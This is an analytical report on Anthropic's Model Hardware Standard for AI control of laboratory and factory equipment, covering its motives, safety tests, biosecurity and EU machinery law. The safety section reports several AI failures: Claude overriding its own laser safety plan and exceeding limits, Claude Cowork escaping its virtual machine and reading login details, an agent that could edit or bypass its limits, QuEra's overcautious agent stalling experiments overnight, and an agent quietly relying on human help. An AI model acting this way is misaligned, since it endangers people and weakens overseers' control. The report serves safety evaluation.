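Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026, two months after the MHS launch. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A hardware standard could serve that purpose whether Anthropic's main motive was science or sales, so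 the legal structure does not show which mattered more.

*Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it has begun to make biological discoveries directly with Claude. Its example is a molecular machine that might become a gene-editing tool. Anthropic also expects AI to greatly speed up biology and medicine and potentially to cure diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

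Investors can sue over misleading statements of fact in a prospectus, so the claim about discoveries already made deserves more weight than a line in a promotional video. The statement about cures is a forecast, which Anthropic words as a belief.

CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents disease research as Anthropic's plan for sustaining growth after the share sale. Mowshowitz, reading the same prospectus, sees the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. The two accounts are compatible, since better models could help Anthropic sell more to drug companies. But CBS treats science as the source of growth, while Mowshowitz treats it as one of many uses for a more capable model.

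Neither Mowshowitz's ten main points from the prospectus nor the passages Turner quotes concern robots, factories or MHS. Both writers chose what interested their readers, so the filing may still mention hardware. But their selections suggest that physical AI, unlike biology, was not a prominent part of what Anthropic offered investors.

### Three explanations for the launch

#### Faster science

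Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Buntz reports that Kemeny described MHS in similar terms, as a step towards compressing "a century of progress" into a decade. Both statements imply research would go about ten times faster.

A speed-up of that size is impossible if AI improves only the part of research that happens on a computer. Suppose AI can shorten a share *p* of a project's time and makes that share *s* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

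1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A protein project might take four weeks of design and four weeks of laboratory tests. If Claude cut the design to two days, that step would be 14 times faster, but the whole project would be less than twice as fast, taking 30 days instead of 56. To make the project ten times faster, AI would have to shorten steps that make up at least 90% of the original time. A company that believes Amodei's forecast therefore has a reason to work on instruments, even if it expects to earn nothing from them.

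Anthropic's actions fit this explanation well. Its agreement with HHMI already included instruments, and its protein study was slowed by the laboratory step that MHS is meant to shorten. The standard can't remove all of the delay, because it can't make cells grow faster or shorten a half-hour incubation. Anthropic also says that many obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability.

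The essay's forecast may be sincere, but it was also meant to persuade, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's aims than the company's actions are. Amodei later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it had been important "to give people something inspiring to fight for".

#### More demand for Claude

Anthropic charges for the use of its models, and a laboratory that runs experiments through Claude around the clock will use them more than one that asks for help with a paper. The drug industry is already an important market. Sanofi says in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* that roughly 60,000 of its employees use a Claude-based assistant every day.

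Two of the companies in the MHS preview were also Claude customers. Genentech says Claude is helping it lay the foundation for "the autonomous labs of the future". Cepheid, a diagnostics company that Danaher owns, uses Claude to draft regulatory documents. These testimonials show that MHS could strengthen Anthropic's relationships with companies that already pay for Claude, but they are poor evidence of how well Claude works because Anthropic selected them.

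The design of MHS limits how much of that money Anthropic can count on. If the standard works with any model, as the company says, a laboratory could connect its instruments with Claude's help and then switch to a cheaper model. Agents also tend to write scripts that do the task without them. QuEra's finished laser recovery, for example, runs without any AI model, so Anthropic earns nothing from it when the laser fails. Uses such as Automata's error handling, which calls Claude whenever certain faults occur, would bring in steadier revenue.

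Anthropic's support for competitors' models looks more like a bet that the market will grow and that Claude will win a good share of it than an attempt to lock laboratories in. MCP worked the same way. It made ChatGPT more useful but also gave Claude more tools, and by December 2025 Anthropic's own directory listed more than 75 MCP connectors.

#### Early influence over the standard

Design choices in a specification are hard to reverse once thousands of drivers depend on them. In MHS, these include what a safety limit can express, how much a driver has to report and which decisions are left to the agent. Anthropic is making these choices now with partners it selected. Its engineers will also know the standard better than anyone else's when it becomes public, so Claude could handle it better than other models for some time.

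Anthropic gives safety as its reason for keeping the preview private. A cautious company would do this before it let anyone connect an AI agent to a heavy robotic arm, but a company seeking influence would do the same, so the private preview is not evidence for one motive over the other.

The transfer of MCP is the best evidence that Anthropic does not plan to control the Model Hardware Standard permanently. It is weaker evidence against a wish for early influence, because Anthropic kept MCP for the year in which competitors adopted it. The maintainers also stayed on after the transfer, and a company can shape a standard for a long time without owning it.

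#### How the explanations fit together

The first two explanations have the most support, and they are compatible. If MHS worked, Anthropic would advance science and sell more of its product, and the prospectus presents biology to investors as both a mission and an opportunity. Turner also quotes an admission that encouraging AI's benefits and guarding against its harms are "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

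That tension could appear in MHS if laboratories wanted something that helped science but not Anthropic, such as equal support for a competitor's agent or a bridge to SiLA 2 that made MHS drivers unnecessary. No such case has arisen in public. The evidence for the third explanation is mostly that Anthropic has the opportunity. A manufacturer might reasonably worry about that opportunity even if Anthropic doesn't intend to use it.

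### Science and manufacturing

Anthropic describes MHS as a standard for laboratories and factories, but its record is much stronger in science. There it has a product, institutional partners, free access for academics, a study with outside laboratory tests and six published MHS pilots. Five of the pilots come from biology or chemistry laboratories, and the sixth, QuEra's, ran on a laser testbed.

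In a promotional video that Buntz quotes, Kemeny says that Anthropic spent the past year putting AI to work "inside labs and manufacturing facilities". Anthropic has not published a result from any of those facilities. The closest it has come is describing a trial by Doosan Robotics, which it says includes automated quality checks and coordinating several robots. Neither Doosan nor Universal Robots, whose arms many factories use, has reported how well MHS works on a production line.

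Manufacturing is also less prominent in what Anthropic's leaders say they hope for. When Amodei summarised the benefits discussed in the 2024 essay, he listed biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. Factories could contribute to economic development, but listing it as a benefit does not amount to a programme for them. Anthropic does not appear to have offered manufacturers anything comparable to Claude Science or its research credits.

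The laboratory results may not transfer easily to factories. A research laboratory changes its procedures often, so it benefits each time an agent shortens the set-up. A factory that makes the same part for three years can spread the cost of a specialist's integration over millions of parts, and a short stoppage may cost it more than the integration did. Many factories already use OPC UA. MHS looks more useful for manufacturers that make small batches and reconfigure their lines every few days, or for finding faults on a stopped line.

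Anthropic's commitment to science is therefore well established, whatever its mix of motives, and MHS follows from work the company had already begun. Its interest in manufacturing so far consists of a stated intention and trials by a few partners.

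## Safety tests, expert concerns and machinery law

An AI agent that controls laboratory or factory equipment creates three main risks. It can cause an accident that hurts someone or damages a sample or machine. It can produce a wrong result that looks right. Someone can also use it to do harm on purpose, which is most worrying in biology. The safety limits in an MHS driver help mainly with accidents.

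| Risk | Example | What a driver's limits can do |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A robotic arm swings too fast near a person | Cap the speed, or refuse to move the arm while a door is open |
| Wrong result | Liquid evaporates from the wells at the edge of a plate | Very little, because every command is within its limits |
| Deliberate misuse | Someone prepares a dangerous substance with a liquid handler | Almost nothing, because the machine makes ordinary movements |

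### What a driver's limits can prevent

According to QuEra, MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, such as the lid being closed. This independence is important because a model can break a safety rule it has learned.

*I gave Claude a laser*, written by a physicist, tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Claude had to estimate the current at which a small laser diode starts to lase, or emit a bright beam, without letting it lase. In more than a dozen runs with eight versions of the prompt, Claude genuinely succeeded once. A warning about eye injuries made no difference. In six runs Claude first wrote a sensible safety plan but didn't follow it, and the diode lased in five of them. A warning in capital letters seemed to work, but only because Claude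 had left the voltage at zero. Claude then raised the current setting to 2.2 amps, more than 100 times what the diode needed, without working out why nothing changed.

In the successful run, the prompt gave the usual range for such diodes, the right voltage and a cut-off of 0.5 milliwatts of light. Claude took small steps and stopped at 0.385 milliwatts. In another run with the same cut-off, it exceeded the limit three times. Numbers in the prompt therefore helped but did not reliably keep the model within the limit. This was a small test and newer models may do better, but a limit in the driver doesn't depend on the model remembering it.

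Someone still has to choose the right limit. A cap of 8 milliamps would have kept this diode from lasing, but whoever set it would have needed to know roughly what answer Claude was looking for. A limit on light output would not require that knowledge, but the driver could detect too much light only after the diode had lased.

A driver that checks each command separately can also miss harm that builds up. In Anthropic's robot-dog accident, for example, the speed was reasonable but the robot walked for too long. The blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that Virginie Ruetten of Janelia relies on MHS to stop an agent from using too much laser power and bleaching a sample (destroying its fluorescence). A thousand scans at a permitted power might still bleach it unless the driver also limits total exposure. The essay points out that even a "read" command can do harm,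 since some measurements use up material or expose a specimen to light.

Under MBF Bioscience's safeguards for ScanImage, the driver checks the whole configuration before a scan, so it can catch a bad combination of settings that are each acceptable alone. MBF has not published test results for these safeguards.

Limits also need protection from the agent. TNW previously reported that Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, could escape its virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment, and read login details on a Mac. An agent with similar access to a laboratory computer might be able to edit its limits or send commands that bypass the driver. A laboratory with a heavy robotic arm would therefore still want a physical emergency stop and limits inside the robot's controller.

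### Carnegie Mellon's six faults

Carnegie Mellon's team tested whether its system would refuse to act when something was wrong. It induced six faults:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- a device that the system could not reach
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved. noze describes this as the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the pilots, and notes that six is a small sample.

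Suppose the system blocks a share *p* of all faults. If faults are independent, the chance that it blocks six in a row is *p*⁶. The lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which that chance is 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/6), or about 54%. The test therefore cannot rule out a system that misses nearly half of all faults. The team would need 72 successes without a miss to raise the lower bound to 95%, and 368 to raise it to 99%.

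Even the 54% figure assumes the six faults were a random sample of those the bench will encounter. The team chose them, so they were all faults somebody had already thought of. All six were also present before anything moved, so the test doesn't show how the system would react if a plate slipped out of the gripper halfway to the reader or somebody reached into the arm's path.

Repeating the same six faults hundreds of times would not help much, because an ordinary software check that blocks movement during one emergency stop will probably block it during the next thousand. Testing a wider range of faults would be more useful, especially if people who did not build the system chose them.

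The team would also need to count how often the system blocks safe actions, since a system that refused every command would score six out of six. Carnegie Mellon's system completed its experiments, so it did not refuse everything, but the published accounts do not include a false-alarm rate.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests further tests with conflicting commands, out-of-date information and agents with revoked access. It also asks laboratories to report every trial and how much human help each one needed. Tetsuwan's bubbles show why reporting human help matters. Anthropic describes an agent that found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. According to the essay, Tetsuwan's own account adds that the system asked a person over Slack to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back.

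### When an agent should ask for approval

QuEra's agent was often too cautious. It stopped for approval before actions it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused all night with nobody there to answer. The team's view, quoted by noze, was that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". QuEra's own article describes the overnight work but doesn't mention the pauses.

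The team's preference makes sense for a testbed, where losing a night of work is probably better than breaking a laser. But even rare pauses can make unattended work impractical. If an agent has a chance *q* of pausing at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps without a pause is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of pausing at each step has a 61% chance of completing 500 steps without a pause. If the chance of pausing is 1 in 100, that falls below 1%. These rates are illustrative because QuEra has not published how often its agent paused.

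Requests for approval also become less useful when there are too many, because someone who has approved forty routine steps may not look carefully at the next one. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* proposes that laboratories approve a procedure and a budget of materials in advance, then require the agent to ask only before departing from them. Good driver limits make this easier because fewer permitted commands can break anything.

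The MHS partners gave their agents different amounts of freedom. At the University of Washington, the agent watched the qPCR curve and asked the researcher whether to stop. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent rejected a result, used a fresh plate and changed the highest concentration without asking anyone, as the team had intended. The sample there was a coloured dye used in place of a drug candidate, so a bad decision would have wasted little more than a plate. The same freedom would be much harder to justify with a patient's only blood sample, even if the machines and their limits were identical.

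### Small errors and wrong results

Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, has raised concerns about the effects of small AI errors in the physical world. In a laboratory, errors can multiply. If each step of a serial dilution adds a 5% error, the concentration after eight steps is about 48% too high (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48), even though each transfer could be well within the liquid handler's limits.

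The final curve might not show the problem either, because a steady dilution error stretches the concentration scale and the points can still lie close to a smooth curve. Carnegie Mellon's agent rejected its first plate because of a poor fit, but a good fit would not have proved that the concentrations were right.

Tetsuwan found a similar error in its own study of pipetting. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, about a third of the variation it measured came from evaporation at the edges of the plates, not from the pipetting. The team already knew about edge evaporation, but the size of the effect surprised them. Their corrections included filling wells to a constant volume and dispensing in random order. They spent more effort on designing the experiments than on the model that learned from them.

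Independent measurements can catch other errors. For example, QuEra's script checks the laser's wavelength to guard against locking to the wrong mode. A limit on the laser's controls could not catch this error, because the settings for a wrong lock may be safe for the equipment.

Laboratories also need records that let people check a result later. According to the essay, Anthropic's account of Tetsuwan's results gives 31 wins in 45 runs and a p-value of about 0.001, which do not match, while Tetsuwan itself reports 33 wins and a p-value of about 0.003, which do. Both accounts give the same improvement, so the main finding still holds, but only the underlying records can show which count is correct.

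### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical and spatial reasoning still requires expert oversight. So far, it has mainly responded by limiting access to MHS while it builds safety evaluations with its partners. It is also preparing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its misuse policies and enforcement. When it open-sources the standard, it plans to publish findings from the preview in its safety guidance.

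As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the roadmap, the evaluations or the findings. Publishing them before the standard would let outside experts look for gaps while Anthropic can still decide who connects an agent to a machine. If Anthropic publishes everything at once, some laboratories may start using MHS before anyone has properly checked the guidance.

Computer security is another gap. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) warns that an attacker who took over an agent, account or driver could send unauthorised commands to equipment. Anthropic's announcement gives no details on how MHS verifies an agent's identity, restricts each user's permissions, isolates equipment from other networks, protects drivers from tampering or records commands. Driver limits would reduce the damage from a stolen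 account only if the attacker could not change them.

### Misuse of automated biology laboratories

A driver cannot detect whether an experiment is dangerous. A liquid handler moves 10 microlitres between two wells in the same way whether the liquid is part of a vaccine study or something harmful. The driver may have no information about what is in the tube, and it cannot determine why someone wants the result. Protection against misuse therefore has to come from controls on AI models, materials and laboratory access.

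Anthropic already has controls on its models. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections, called ASL-3. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier Claude model on some related tests, although Anthropic acknowledged that testing for dangerous capabilities is difficult. The company also checks organisations that want access to "dual-use" abilities, which can be both useful and harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* announces an expansion of these checks for life sciences and cybersecurity.

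These controls apply to Claude and not to MHS. Because the standard is meant to work with any model, a laboratory could connect one with weaker safeguards. A finished script can also run without an AI model, which might have refused the request. Anthropic can decide who gets the standard during the preview, but it will lose most of that control when MHS becomes open source.

Controls on materials don't depend on which model someone uses. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded research institutions to use suppliers that do both. But in October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After updates, the software caught most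 of them.

A rule about DNA orders does not cover everything an automated laboratory can do. Remote laboratories can also verify their customers' identities, have a specialist review unusual requests and keep records of what they ran. They can spot misuse more easily than is possible from a device driver because they see the whole procedure. A private laboratory with its own equipment has no outside operator to make these checks, so it depends on its institution's biosafety rules and on controls over the materials it buys.

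MHS could make misuse easier by reducing the need for specialist programming. But it does not supply equipment or biological materials, and Genentech's experts still had to explain a foaming sample to Claude. There appears to be no public report of anyone using MHS to cause harm. The risk would grow if models became better at handling physical problems and more laboratories gave outsiders remote access.

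### Whether an MHS file is a safety component in Europe

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or put into service in the EU. TNW argues that an MHS file limiting a robotic arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so its author "may find they have written a regulated safety component".

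This is possible, because the regulation's definition of a safety component includes software. But under the text that the EU adopted in 2023, the software also has to meet several conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to perform a safety function.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- Its maker places it on the market separately from the machine.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

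The second condition excludes many MHS limits. A temperature cap that only stops an incubator from spoiling samples is not a safety component. A speed limit on an arm could be one if people rely on it for protection. The case for calling it a safety component is weaker if the arm's own controller already keeps people safe and the MHS limit is just an extra precaution.

The third condition makes TNW's "whoever writes that file" too broad:

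| Who supplies the limit | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A robot maker, inside a new arm | Part of the product that the maker has to assess |
| A company, in a separate driver meant to protect people | Possibly a safety component |
| A laboratory, for its own bench | Probably not a separate safety component, though the laboratory may be responsible for the machine it has assembled |

When the driver is separate, it is a more natural candidate than the file because it enforces the limits the file lists. Giving the driver away would not necessarily avoid the rules, because EU product law also covers free products that a business supplies as part of its commercial activity.

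#### When an independent check is compulsory

TNW's subheading that machinery safety functions "are about to need a notified body" is true only for certain categories. A notified body is an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules. The AI-related categories cover safety functions that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". A fixed rule that stops an arm from exceeding a set speed does not learn, even if an AI agent sends the commands. Makers of some other safety components can still assess their own products if they follow the relevant European standards.

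An AI model that used camera images to determine when to stop the arm for a nearby person would be more likely to need an independent check. Even then, lawyers could disagree about whether a model that stops learning after release has self-evolving behaviour.

#### Research equipment and older machines

The regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A microscope rig that scientists build for one project might qualify, but a commercial liquid handler or robotic arm does not become exempt just because a research laboratory buys it. The old directive had the same exemption, and under the European Commission's guidance it did not cover permanent laboratory equipment for general research. Factories cannot use the exemption for their production lines.

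Laboratories can keep using machines that complied with the old directive when they went on sale. However, someone who later changes a machine, including its software, in a way its maker did not plan may take on the maker's legal duties. This happens if the change affects safety enough to require certain new protective measures. Connecting an agent to an old arm could count as such a change if the arm then moved in ways its existing guards could not handle. A laboratory would be in a stronger position if it used a driver from the arm's maker, because the maker would have planned for that use.

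The regulation also requires makers to protect safety-critical software from accidental or deliberate corruption and to keep evidence of changes to it. This could be a difficulty for MHS, which lets users describe limits in ordinary language. If people's safety depended on one of those limits, the maker would need to control who could edit it and keep a record of each change.

These rules may not be final. In May 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the regulation, mainly on digital paperwork and common technical specifications. The proposals do not target the definition of a safety component, but EU lawmakers have also been revising the rules for AI in products. A company that plans to sell an MHS driver in Europe should check for changes to the 2023 text.
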